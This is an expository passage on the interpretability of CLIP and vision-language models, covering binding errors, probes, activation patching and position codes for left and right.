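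A wrong caption also can't show which part of CLIP failed. Either its image encoder or its text encoder could lose the pairing, or both could keep it in forms that don't match. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped 56% of the time on one set of scenes and 50% to 51% of the time on two others. But a probe on the image vectors from the first set identified a given object's colour with 96% accuracy, and a probe on the text vectors was always right. Both probes were tested on pairings that weren't in their training data.

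Guessing, which would have been right about 12% of the time, is too weak a baseline. The team also trained encoders to recognise colours and shapes without pairing them, and probes on those still scored 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP's 96% and 100% are clearly better, though the gap for text is fairly small. Applying a single linear transformation to CLIP's text vectors considerably improved its choice of captions. For colours and shapes, at least, CLIP's errors seem to come largely from a mismatch between its image and text codes rather than from the lack of a code.

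### Does the geometry force the failure?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that the problem is more fundamental. CLIP scales its vectors to length 1 and scores a match by the angle between them. According to the paper, no encoder, however well trained, could place its vectors so that this score reflects both what a scene contains and which attributes belong to which objects.

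The first step concerns a picture of two objects, x and y. Its vector should be close to the vectors for x and y and far from those for everything else. If the vectors for all objects roughly cancel out when added together, the best position is in the direction of x + y. The second step concerns attributes. A red car should be closer to a black car than to a ball, so adding an attribute a to an object x should change its vector only slightly:

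x with a = (1 − δ)x + pa

Here δ is small, and p sets the size of the shift towards a. For two objects with attributes a and b, the sum has the direction of

(1 − δ)(x + y) + pa + qb

where q does for b what p does for a. Nothing in this sum records whether a belongs to x or to y, so a red car with a black ball gets the same vector as a black car with a red ball. Kang and colleagues extend the argument to spatial relations and negation, and conclude that retraining CLIP can't solve the problem.

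The derivation explains well why an additive code will fail, but it doesn't show that every encoder meeting the stated requirement must be additive. That requirement is only that a picture of x and y be *closer* to x and y than to other objects. The proof instead requires the picture to be as close to x and y as possible, which prevents its code from carrying any other information.

In a small example, red, blue, cube and sphere each have a dimension, and a fifth dimension codes the pairing. Before scaling to length 1, a red cube with a blue sphere is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5) and a blue cube with a red sphere is (1, 1, 1, 1, −0.5). Both are still closer to "red" than to "green", which would need a sixth dimension. But their cosine similarity is 3.75 / 4.25, or 0.88, so they are no longer the same vector, and a caption with the right pairing would score higher than one with the wrong pairing.

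The fifth number works for these four concepts, but a useful model needs a rule that supplies such numbers for any combination. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, looked for such a rule in CLIP. They found that CLIP's vector for a scene is approximately the sum of vectors for its objects. Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's gave a vector that behaved like the one for the edited scene. But the vector for a red cube contained more than a part for "red" and a part for "cube". When the team removed those parts from the image vectors, probes could hardly identify colours and shapes separately, but their accuracy at identifying whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%. Some of the remaining information about whole objects doesn't depend on training, since accuracy on the same test with an untrained network was 71% before the removal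 and 66% after.

CLIP seems to lack a consistent way of making the vector for a new object from its colour and shape. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from a list of the colours and shapes in each scene. For objects left out of training, the predicted image vectors usually contained the right colours and shapes but identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. If CLIP's image and text encoders each learned pairings of colour and shape case by case, we would not expect them to agree on a pairing that neither had learned. The result depends on which networks the team used to look for a rule, although two other methods gave similar results.

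The team also trained models from scratch that compare single vectors as CLIP does. With 125,000 possible objects, models that had seen 30% of them did worse than chance on new ones, but models that had seen 40% were almost perfect, even when the wrong options swapped attributes between the two objects in the scene. Their vectors fitted a rule that multiplies concepts together, much as the earlier example multiplied objects by roles. The scenes were synthetic, and the main experiments used symbolic descriptions instead of pixels, but the result still contradicts the claim that this kind of space cannot bind attributes. The team did not test spatial relations, so whether the space can bind those remains open.

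In an experiment that doesn't depend on their proof, Kang and colleagues kept CLIP's separate vectors for each image patch and each word, and trained a small network on the similarities between them. Accuracy on a test of spatial relations rose from 31% to 64%, with chance at 25%. CLIP's encoders therefore produce useful information about position that CLIP doesn't use when it compares a single image vector with a single text vector. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) offers a way to measure this kind of loss by comparing the binding information in a vision transformer's single summary token with that in its full set of patch tokens.

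### Interference between objects

Vision-language models still make binding errors, even though they can use many visual tokens for each image and don't have to compress a scene into one vector. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) attributes these errors to interference between objects that share features. If a network uses one code for "green" wherever green appears, a scene with several green things and several triangles gives it many opportunities to combine colors and shapes wrongly. People make similar mistakes when they don't have time to attend to objects one by one.

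The account predicts that errors depend on which features the objects share, not only on how many there are. In one test, four leading models of the time always found a green circle among up to 50 red ones. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. The second task can't be done by colour or shape alone, so the difference supports the account. The difference could also reflect sharpness of vision, since an L is harder to tell from a T than green is from red. But a version with red spheres among green spheres and red cubes gave similar results, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

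Another test varied the number of "feature triplets" in a scene. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet because two of them share a colour and two share a shape. The likely mistake is to report a yellow X. The models made more errors when describing scenes with more triplets, but the measure counted every kind of error. It would be stronger evidence if the models reported a yellow X more often than, say, a yellow star when the scene contained no stars.

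Campbell and colleagues argue that these binding errors imply a compositional code, which builds objects from reusable features. They reason that if a network had a separate code for every combination of colour and shape, its objects wouldn't interfere with one another. With a compositional code, what a network learns about red triangles can help it with other red things. The errors would then be a predictable result of a principled code, at least until the network has a way to keep objects apart.

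These errors are not enough to infer a compositional code, though. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* includes a version of CLIP fine-tuned on the two-object scenes. It was right on 87% of the training scenes but only 0.25% of scenes with new combinations, which suggests that it had memorised particular pairings. Yet its errors on the new scenes looked like binding errors. It got only the colour wrong in 48% of them, only the shape in 47%, and both in about 5%, much like the original CLIP. Part of the reason is that the options always included two captions with swapped features. A model that has memorised familiar pairings can therefore choose the same wrong captions as one that has lost track of which features go together.

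Reducing the load on a model is a better test of interference. In a shape-matching task, Campbell and colleagues showed either all the pairs of shapes in one image or each pair in its own image. With separate images, GPT-4v's accuracy at naming every feature rose from 85% to 100%, and its accuracy on the matching task rose from 91% to 99%. The model could evidently code and use the features, and had trouble only when it had to handle all the objects together. Separate images also make each object's position easier to describe, so the improvement may not come entirely from less interference.

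Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) provide more direct support in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*. They report that vision-language models keep objects distinct using a kind of spatial index, a marker for an object's place that doesn't depend on what the object is, and they trace binding errors to failures of this mechanism. If that holds up, at least some of these models have a code for binding and misread scenes when it fails.

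CLIP's failures don't fit the interference account so well, because they occur with only two objects in an uncluttered scene. The probes suggest that CLIP codes many pairings of colour and shape, but in a form that its image and text encoders don't share. It remains a serious possibility that CLIP has no code for spatial relations. One could test this by training a probe to tell which of two objects is in front, using scenes that never show the cylinder and the cube together. If the probe then failed on a cylinder in front of a cube, despite reading both shapes correctly, CLIP's image vector would probably contain no general code for which object is in front, or at least none that a simple probe can read.

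## Testing a proposed code inside the network

If a probe could predict from CLIP's image vector which of two objects is in front, the vector would contain that information, but CLIP's choice of caption might not depend on it. To find out, a researcher has to change that information in the vector and see whether the choice of caption changes too.

There are four main methods, and each supports a different inference:

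| Method | What a positive result supports | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the activity for different pictures | The property affects how the activity is organised | Similarities can change without any change in the answers |
| Training a probe | The activity contains information about the property | The network may not use that information |
| Removing a component | The answer depends on the component | A backup hides the effect, or the removal does general damage |
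| Swapping activity between two runs | The swapped part carries something that determines the answer | The swap creates activity that the network never produces |

### A toy network

Suppose one layer of a network has three units, a, b and c. Each is −1 when a cup is on the left and +1 when it is on the right. The readout, the step that turns this activity into an answer, computes a + b and ignores c, so it gives −2 for "left" and +2 for "right". The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the activity for a cup on the left.

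| Change | a, b, c | Readout | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, −1, −1 | −2 | Left |
| Set a to zero | 0, −1, −1 | −1 | Left |
| Set a and b to zero | 0, 0, −1 | 0 | Undecided |
| Copy a and b from a run with the cup on the right | 1, 1, −1 | +2 | Right |
| Add 2.83 to c | −1, −1, 1.83 | −2 | Left |

Copying a and b moves two units by 2 each, a total distance of √(2² + 2²), or 2.83. The change to c is just as large but has no effect, so the size of the disturbance can't explain why the copy flipped the answer.

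A probe trained on c alone would always predict the cup's position correctly, even though c has no effect on the answer. Setting a to zero would also mislead an experimenter, because b alone is enough to keep the answer at "left".

Activation patching means copying activity from one run of the network into another. It is called an interchange intervention if the experimenter copies only the part thought to represent one property.

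### Comparing similarities

The simplest method is to record a network's activity for many pictures, without altering that activity, and calculate how similar it is for each pair. If the network codes "on" separately from the objects, its activity for a book on a box should be more similar to its activity for a phone on a tin than to its activity for a phone in a tin, provided the pictures are otherwise equally alike.

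However, similarity depends on the scale of each unit, and the readout can compensate for scale. For example, one unit might be +1 for right and −1 for left, and another +1 for blue and −1 for red. A blue cup on the right is then (1, 1), a red cup on the right (1, −1) and a blue cup on the left (−1, 1). The first has a cosine similarity of 0 with each of the others. If we multiply the position unit by 10 and divide its weight in the readout by 10, the network's answers stay the same. But the two cups on the right now have a similarity of 0.98 and the two blue cups −0.98, so position seems to dominate the network.

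### What a probe can show

Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activity by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The tester trains it on labelled pictures and scores it on new ones. Testers keep the probe this simple because a more flexible one may solve the task by itself, which would make its success weak evidence about the network. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) makes this point, though in its preliminary experiments flexible probes scored higher but led to the same conclusions.

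A probe can also succeed too easily to be informative. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe perfectly separated different kinds of task at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. Superficial differences in wording were enough to separate them, so the probe's accuracy did not show where in the model the relevant processing happened.

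A probe's accuracy is ambiguous whether it is high or low. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that high accuracy may reflect information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. Low accuracy may mean that the information is missing or that it is in a form the probe can't read.

The clearest demonstration in a vision model is in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025), which studied a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. Huang and Chang made pairs of pictures, one with two shapes and the other with one of them erased, and copied ("patched") activity between the two runs. The most informative token was the one for the shape in both pictures. Copying its middle-layer activity from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the model's count from 1 to 2, although that part of the image was identical in both. Yet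 probes at those layers recovered the count only poorly from such tokens. In the final layers, probes on these tokens were more than 90% accurate, but patching the tokens had no effect.

The result for the final layers is partly due to the model's design. A standard vision transformer classifies the image from a single summary token, so information that stays in the other tokens can't affect the answer. But the summary token showed a similar mismatch. Probes could read the count from it with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, while patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the other tokens were still sending information to the summary token, which would overwrite the patch. They call this explanation preliminary, and the study covers one small model and 20 pairs of pictures. Still, it shows that probes can miss activity that affects the answer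 and detect information that has no effect on it.

### Removing and swapping

Experimenters usually remove a component by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many inputs. If the model's answer changes, it depended on the component in some way, but the change may only reflect general damage to the network. The experiment therefore needs a comparison with other removals of the same size. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes this comparison for features that a probe had identified. Removing features used by both the probe and the model flipped the model's output substantially more often than removing an equal number of features used only by the probe, or an equal number chosen at random.

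Swapping has an advantage over removal, because it predicts a particular new answer. An experimenter who copies "right" into a "left" run expects "right", and damage would seldom produce exactly that. But the experimenter has to know which part of the activity to copy, and real properties rarely have their own units as they do in the toy network. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for a change of coordinates A that gathers a property into a few coordinates. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the patched activity as

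ĥ = A⁻¹[(I − D) A h_target + D A h_source]

Here h_target is the activity in the run being changed and h_source is the activity in the other run. D selects the coordinates for the property, and I − D keeps the rest. The search adjusts A until the swaps produce the answers that the proposed code predicts, while the network's weights stay fixed. The experimenter then tests A on new pairs.

### Activity the network never produces

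A swap may give the right answer for the wrong reason, because it can move a network's activity outside its natural range. Suppose the natural values of two units all lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle, but taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention also moved real models' activity outside its natural range.

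This is harmless if the rest of the network ignores the difference, as the readout ignores c in the toy network. Grant and colleagues also constructed a small example in which it isn't harmless. Four units feed three later ones, and the network answers "A" if the later units add up to more than zero. The experimenter takes the average difference between the A and B inputs, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to each B input:

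| Input | First four units | Three later units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, changed | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, changed | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both changed inputs make the network answer "A", as the experimenter hoped, but not in the way it normally does. In case 1, the whole score comes from the third later unit, which is silent for every natural input. In case 2, the score comes from a unit that A does use, but only because the fourth of the first units is at 0.5 instead of 0, its value for A. Setting that unit to 0 reduces both scores to zero.

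How often this happens in practice is uncertain. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the experimenters knew which interventions relied on them. Two standard measures of the distance between patched and natural activity did worse than chance at detecting these interventions on a task of choosing "he" or "she". DAS also tended to find the pathways. When it was trained with pathways that showed up in single units, they were responsible for most of the decision in 81–100% of its successes on that task.

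Unmodified models gave more reassuring results. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later units outside their usual range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30% for one restricted kind of DAS on a grammar task.

To detect such cases, Liu and Chen keep each later unit within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the decision remains. In the example from Grant and colleagues, this would catch case 1, because the third later unit would have to stay at zero. It would miss case 2, where each later unit is within its range for A. Liu and Chen had the same difficulty with pathways that kept every unit within its range, and they regard it as unsolved.

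Another precaution is to make an equally unnatural change elsewhere. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), patching changed a language model's activity by similar amounts at two neighbouring positions in the text, but it recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence at one and −1.4% at the other. General disruption can't explain that difference, though a hidden pathway at the position with the higher recovery still could.

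### Same or different

For years, deciding whether two shapes are the same was a standard example of what neural networks could not learn. Convolutional networks trained on pairs of outline shapes usually learned the training examples but did no better than chance on new shapes. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, confirmed this for networks trained from scratch, but found that networks first trained on other images did much better. A CLIP vision transformer fine-tuned on outline shapes was right on 99.6% of new outlines and on 97–99% of handwritten characters, textured shapes and photographs of objects. The same kind of model fine-tuned on photographs scored 100% on new photographs but 50%, which is chance, on the outlines. Transformers generally compared colour or texture when they could, and learned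 to compare shape only when the training pictures had neither.

These scores don't show how the successful networks made the comparison. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, therefore examined a CLIP vision transformer trained on two tasks. The simpler task was to determine whether two objects matched in both shape and colour. The harder task was to determine whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, so two matching pairs counted as "same" and so did two mismatched pairs.

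Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others. In the first half of the network, the tokens of each object drew mainly on one another. Around the middle, they began to draw on those of the other object, and on the harder task, attention between the two pairs then peaked. Lepori and colleagues call these the perceptual and relational stages. Attention patterns alone are modest evidence, because they show where information could flow but not what the network does with it. DINOv2, another pretrained transformer, showed a similar two-stage pattern on realistic pictures of 3D objects but was right only 48% of the time, compared with 93.9% for CLIP.

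The interventions are stronger evidence. To test the perceptual stage, the team took a picture of two objects that differed only in colour, so the correct answer was "different". They then used DAS to copy the colour of an object in a second picture into one of these objects, so that the two colours would match. If the network represents colour separately from shape, its answer should change to "same". The answer to the second picture was also "different", so copying an overall answer could not have produced this change. The swaps worked in the early layers for both colour and shape. Copying from the wrong object in the second picture worked no better than chance. From layer 5 onwards, the original swaps failed too, presumably because the network had already compared the objects.

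Lepori and colleagues used the harder task to test the relational stage. They trained probes to tell whether a pair of objects was the same or different. The probes' accuracy reached its ceiling around layer 5 and stayed there. The team then added the direction that the probe used for "different" to the network's activity for a matching pair. At layer 5, this reliably made the network treat the pair as different. It didn't in deeper layers, although the probes were just as accurate there. Adding the "same" direction to a pair that already matched had little effect, so adding a vector did not by itself disrupt the judgement.

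There is good evidence that layer 5 has a general code for "same" and "different", because the same direction worked for pairs with many different shapes and colours. It is less clear how abstract the comparison is. The team replaced the activity representing both objects' colours or shapes with invented activity. The network could often compare sums of the activity for two real objects, and to some extent averages, but not random vectors. It may be unable to compare unfamiliar properties, or the random vectors may have been too unlike what its later layers normally receive.

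### Tracing failures to a stage

Lepori and colleagues also studied networks that failed. They trained vision transformers from scratch on only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour, then tried two additions to the training. One rewarded the network for keeping shape and colour in separate parts of its activity. The other rewarded attention within objects in the early layers and between objects in the later ones.

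| Task | Addition to training | Accuracy on familiar combinations | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Two objects | Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Two objects | Staged attention | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Two pairs | None | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Two pairs | Separate shape and colour | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Two pairs | Staged attention | 50.1% | 50.1% |
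| Two pairs | Both | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either addition was enough for the simpler task, but the harder task needed both. A network can therefore fail because it hasn't separated the properties of each object, or because it doesn't compare the objects properly. These two causes aren't fully separate, since staged attention affects both steps.

This experiment explains why a network fails to learn the task, not why a trained network gets one picture wrong. To investigate a single error, a tester could patch one stage at a time. If a network wrongly calls a red star and an orange star "same", the tester could replace the early activity for the orange star with activity from a picture where the network recognised the star as orange. If the answer changes to "different", the error was probably perceptual. If the answer is still "same" even though the patched colour is clearly orange, the error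 more likely comes from the comparison.

### A blue strawberry inside the network

The recoloured objects made by Golovanevsky and colleagues allow a similar test of whether an answer comes from the picture or from memory. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed 467 of these objects to five VLMs with 3 to 10 billion parameters and asked about both the colour in the picture and each object's usual colour.

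The models identified the colour in the picture with at least 86% accuracy. They also named an object's usual colour with 92–96% accuracy when the picture showed it in that colour. When the picture showed a different colour, accuracy on the usual colour fell to between 18% and 56%, as the models tended to report the colour shown. GPT-5 made the opposite error on altered illusions, where it gave the remembered answer instead of the one that matched the picture.

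To find the components responsible, the team ran each model on the same blue strawberry with both questions and patched activity between the runs. They measured the effect with a restoration score:

R = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_source − Δ_target)

Δ is the model's score for "red" minus its score for "blue". Suppose Δ is +3 in a first run, where the question is about the usual colour, and −5 in a second, where it is about the picture. If copying one head's activity from the second run into the first lowers Δ to −1, R is (−1 − 3) / (−5 − 3), or 0.5. Copying that activity has reproduced half of the difference between the runs and changed the answer from "red" to "blue".

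Most heads had scores near zero. A small number, mostly in the second half of the network, had large effects in the expected direction. The team then set the output of all these heads to zero and counted how often the answer switched to the competing colour:

| Model | Heads removed | Pictures tested | Usual colour: answers switched | Colour in the picture: answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
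| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 of 576 | 73 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 of 784 | 212 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 80 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 of 208 | 121 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 of 672 | 177 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

These are large effects for so few heads. General damage is unlikely to explain them, because the models could still name the colour in the picture, and when they got the usual colour wrong, they gave the colour shown. The case would be stronger if the paper had reported a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

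Some heads in the late layers add the answer itself, meaning that their output points towards a particular colour word. Most of the other heads affect where the answer comes from. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, these heads draw less on the image and more on the text when the question is about the usual colour. In PaliGemma, they draw on the image about equally for both questions but take different information from it.

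Lietzow and colleagues found no comparably small set of heads that was essential for answering with the colour in the picture. When they kept the question fixed and swapped the normal picture for the recoloured one, they identified another set of heads, 61% of which had also appeared in the first analysis. Removing the influential heads switched between 1.8% and 40.6% of the answers about the picture. The seen colour therefore seems to reach the answer by several routes, while the remembered colour depends on a few heads. The team describes the seen colour as the default, which the remembered colour can override.

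The patching results suggest a limit to this description. When the team replaced one influential head's activity in a usual-colour run with its activity from the other run, the answer changed to the colour shown in a reported 27% to 74% of cases. The opposite swap produced the remembered colour at most 2.6% of the time. The heads are usually necessary for the remembered colour, but a single one is hardly ever enough to produce it.

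The study also shows that heads can back each other up. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing all 21 heads switched many answers, but 85.5% of those answers would not have switched if any one head had been removed alone. An experimenter who tested the heads one at a time would have concluded that none mattered much. In PaliGemma 3B, by contrast, removing one particular head switched 58.7% of the answers.

The mechanism doesn't seem to be limited to colour. The team repeated the analysis on odd scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and recovered most of the same heads. Removing the influential heads switched 38–59% of the answers that came from memory and 4–14% of those that came from the picture. However, each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures, and the difference was not statistically significant for LLaVA-NeXT.

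The study's main weakness for explaining misreadings is its choice of pictures. Lietzow and colleagues analysed only those for which a model answered both questions correctly, which was 73 of 467 for Qwen-VL 3B. Their results therefore explain how the models correctly answer "red". When a model wrongly answers "blue", the natural guess is that the same heads had too little effect, but the study didn't test this. Copying the heads' activity from a successful run into a failed one could test it. The copied activity should come from another red object, because activity from a banana should make the model answer "yellow".

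### The minimum evidence for a code

To attribute a misreading to a code, a tester needs to show that the code is present when the misreading occurs, that changing it changes the answer as predicted, and that a comparable control change does not. Lepori and colleagues came close to this standard with judgements of "same" and "different", but those judgements were mostly correct. The evidence from the VLM that misjudged where a slanting line would hit a row of dots meets only the first condition, because the model coded the line's angle accurately and that code did not explain its wrong choice.

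Suppose a model labels the Müller-Lyer line with the tails as longer, and a tester suspects that the model's code for length includes part of the tails. The tester trains a probe on the network's responses to plain lines, whose length isn't correlated with their thickness, colour or position, and checks it on new plain lines. The probe should do clearly better than one trained the same way on an untrained network. The tester then applies it to the Müller-Lyer figure. If both shafts are 100 pixels long, the probe might read 110 for the line with the tails and 100 for the other.

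That would show that the code is present and that its error is the expected size. The tester then shifts the activity for the line with the tails along the probe's direction by the equivalent of 10 pixels, which should change the answer to "same". A shift of 20 pixels should make the model choose the other line. If the model is only repeating how people describe the figure, neither shift should change its answer.

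As a control, the tester makes an equally large change along a direction that represents the line's colour. The model should still choose the line with the tails. If it answers "same" instead, the first change may have worked only because any change of that size makes the model stop choosing a line.

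## How models code left, right and order

To answer "Is the red square left of the blue one?", a vision-language model needs the positions of the two squares. It could get them from three sources. The vision encoder attaches a position code to each patch of the image. The language model numbers the visual tokens and processes them in a fixed order. The content of a patch can also show a direction, as a printed letter or a hand does, although a plain square looks the same in a mirror. In 2026, several teams used patching and similar interventions to find out which of these sources models rely on and where the information goes next.

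### How a left-right code can arise in training

If a network treated both sides of an image alike, it could detect a red square and a blue one but not tell which was on the left. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained small CLIP-style models from scratch to see how they learn to tell left from right. Each image was a row of ten pixels, in which an object took up one pixel and a number stood for its category. The captions had the form "17 is on the left of 19". In a typical run with 20 categories, the models were trained on pairs from 15 of them and tested on pairs from the other five, which had appeared only singly in training. Accuracy on these new pairs rose with the number of categories in training, while more varied layouts made little difference.

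To examine the mechanism, the team reduced the vision encoder to one layer with four attention heads. One head drew mostly on the right-hand object, whatever its category, and the other three drew more on the left-hand one. These biases came mainly from an attention gradient, in which a head's score for a position rose or fell steadily from left to right.

Suppose a head's score for an object goes up by 0.3 with each step to the right, and red objects get an extra 0.5. The table shows how the head divides its attention between two squares, ignoring the background:

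| Picture | Score for red | Score for blue | Attention on red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red at position 3, blue at 7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 33% |
| Red at position 7, blue at 3 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 85% |
| Either picture, without the gradient | 0.5 | 0 | 62% |

With the gradient, the head attends more to the right-hand square in both pictures, even though it also attends more to red. Without the gradient, its attention is the same for both pictures.

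When Yamamoto and colleagues removed the gradient from a trained model, its accuracy at telling left from right fell to about 50%, although it still recognised which objects were present. Accuracy also fell to 50% when they removed position from the information that the heads pass on, so the gradient is only part of the mechanism. The gradient appeared again with small two-dimensional images, where the model answered correctly for about 98% of new pairs. It is still unclear whether large models trained on photographs learn the same mechanism.

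The text encoder can also be the obstacle. When each image had two correct captions, one with "left" and one with "right", a one-layer text encoder failed to learn the relation. Adding a second layer to the text encoder solved this, while the vision encoder still had only one.

### Mirroring only the position code

In a large model, an experimenter can change the position code directly. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, did this in November 2026 with models from three series. InternVL3 adds a learned position vector to each patch once, before the first layer. Qwen2.5-VL rotates each patch's activity in every layer, by angles that depend on its row and column, and Qwen3-VL does both. The team renumbered the columns from right to left:

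w′ = W − 1 − w

Here w is a patch's column, counted from 0, and W is the number of columns. Every pixel stays in place, but the encoder treats each patch as if it were on the other side. If the model relies on this code, it should give the same answer as when the picture is actually flipped.

The main test used 383 left-right questions about photographs from the CV-Bench benchmark. The table's last two columns cover only questions that a model answered correctly for both the original and the flipped photograph.

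| Model | Original answer matches answer to flipped photograph | Match after mirroring the encoder's code | Answers changed by mirroring the encoder's code | Answers changed by mirroring the language model's numbering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 46.0% | 87.5% | 83.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6% | 93.2% | 95.4% | 0.3% |
| InternVL3-2B | 19.8% | 84.3% | 88.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3% | 89.6% | 93.9% | 2.0% |

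The first figure for Qwen2.5-VL-3B is high mainly because this model tends to answer "left" whatever the picture shows. The table's last column is weak evidence for the Qwen2.5-VL models, because their design makes the column numbers in the language model almost irrelevant. The edit was much larger in InternVL3 but still changed few answers. Reversing the order of the visual tokens entering the language model changed only 0.3% to 2.9% of answers across the three series.

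In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the effect came almost entirely from four of the encoder's 32 layers, the only ones in which every patch can attend to every other patch. Mirroring the code in those four layers changed as many answers as mirroring it in all 32. Mirroring it in the last layer alone changed 72.5% of answers, while mirroring it in the 28 layers outside those four changed 6.7%.

### Reversal or disruption

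When a question has only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes a model's answer will produce the opposite one. Enhao Cui and colleagues therefore also scrambled the columns at random. Scrambles that happened to reverse the two objects changed the answer more often than scrambles that kept their order, by 19 to 31 percentage points, so the order of the objects in the position code matters. But the scrambles that kept the order still changed 17% to 44% of answers, so disruption accounts for a good part of the effect.

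Another control moved every column by half the width of the image, wrapping around at the edge. With eight columns, numbered 0 to 7, a red square in column 1 and a blue one in column 6 would move to columns 5 and 2, which reverses their order. If the blue square were in column 3, they would move to columns 5 and 7, which keeps their order. A model that compares the two positions should change its answer only in the first case. The other three models changed their answers more often when the order was reversed, but InternVL3-2B changed 97% of its answers when the order stayed the same and 83% when it was reversed. This would make sense if its answer depended partly on which half of the image the red square was in. The experiments can't distinguish such a code from one for "left of" in any of the four models.

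What'sUp, a benchmark with four possible answers ("left", "right", "on" and "under"), gives better evidence that the answers really reverse. It consists of photographs of household objects in controlled arrangements. Mirroring the encoder's code switched 72% to 95% of the left-right answers to the opposite side. When random scrambles changed the Qwen models' answers, the share that moved to the opposite side was mostly below the one-third expected by chance. But the half-width shift reversed about as many answers as the mirror did, so the reversal isn't specific to an exact mirror image.

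The mirrored code also damaged other abilities. On 788 counting questions, accuracy in the two Qwen2.5-VL models fell by 15.6 and 18.3 points when the team mirrored the code's columns, and by 22.8 and 25.9 points when they mirrored its rows. Flipping the photographs themselves had no such effect. The models could no longer read single printed words, but about a third of their attempts began with the word's last letters in reverse order, compared with 3% to 4% for an unrelated word. A mirrored position code predicts this backwards reading. The drop in counting is harder to explain this way, since a mirror image contains the same number of things. It suggests that the edit also disrupts the encoder more generally.

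### Order in the background

Information about a square's position spreads beyond the square's own tokens. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied five VLMs using pictures of three coloured squares in a row or column. A typical prompt was "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". Four models were right at least 98% of the time, but Pixtral-12B was right only 55% of the time.

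The team first looked at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. They replaced its activity with that from a run with different colours and the opposite direction. In the first 20 layers of Qwen2-VL-7B, this had no effect. In the last five, the model named the colour from the other picture. In the three layers between, it named the square in its own picture that had the same place in the row as the other picture's answer. The activity copied in those three layers seems to represent something like "the third square", without a colour.

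To find where this information comes from, the team trained probes to read a square's position in the row from its visual tokens, just before they enter the language model. The probes were almost perfectly accurate. The team then applied them to the empty background and found that background tokens also encoded the position of the nearest square, in strips running across the picture.

The team made two swaps to test whether the model uses the strips. Suppose the squares are red, green and blue from left to right, and the model is asked what is left of green. In object patching, the team replaced the red square's tokens with those of a red square on the right of another picture, and the blue square's tokens with those of a blue square on the left. The colours stayed in place, but their position information was swapped. This did not reliably change the answer. In strip patching, the team swapped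 the surrounding strips as well, and the answer switched from "red" to "blue".

This is good evidence that position information outside the objects affects the answer. It is less clear how much the background contributes by itself, because patching a strip replaces far more of the picture than patching a square. In Qwen2-VL-7B, a square covers 4 of the 144 visual tokens, while a strip four columns wide can cover 48.

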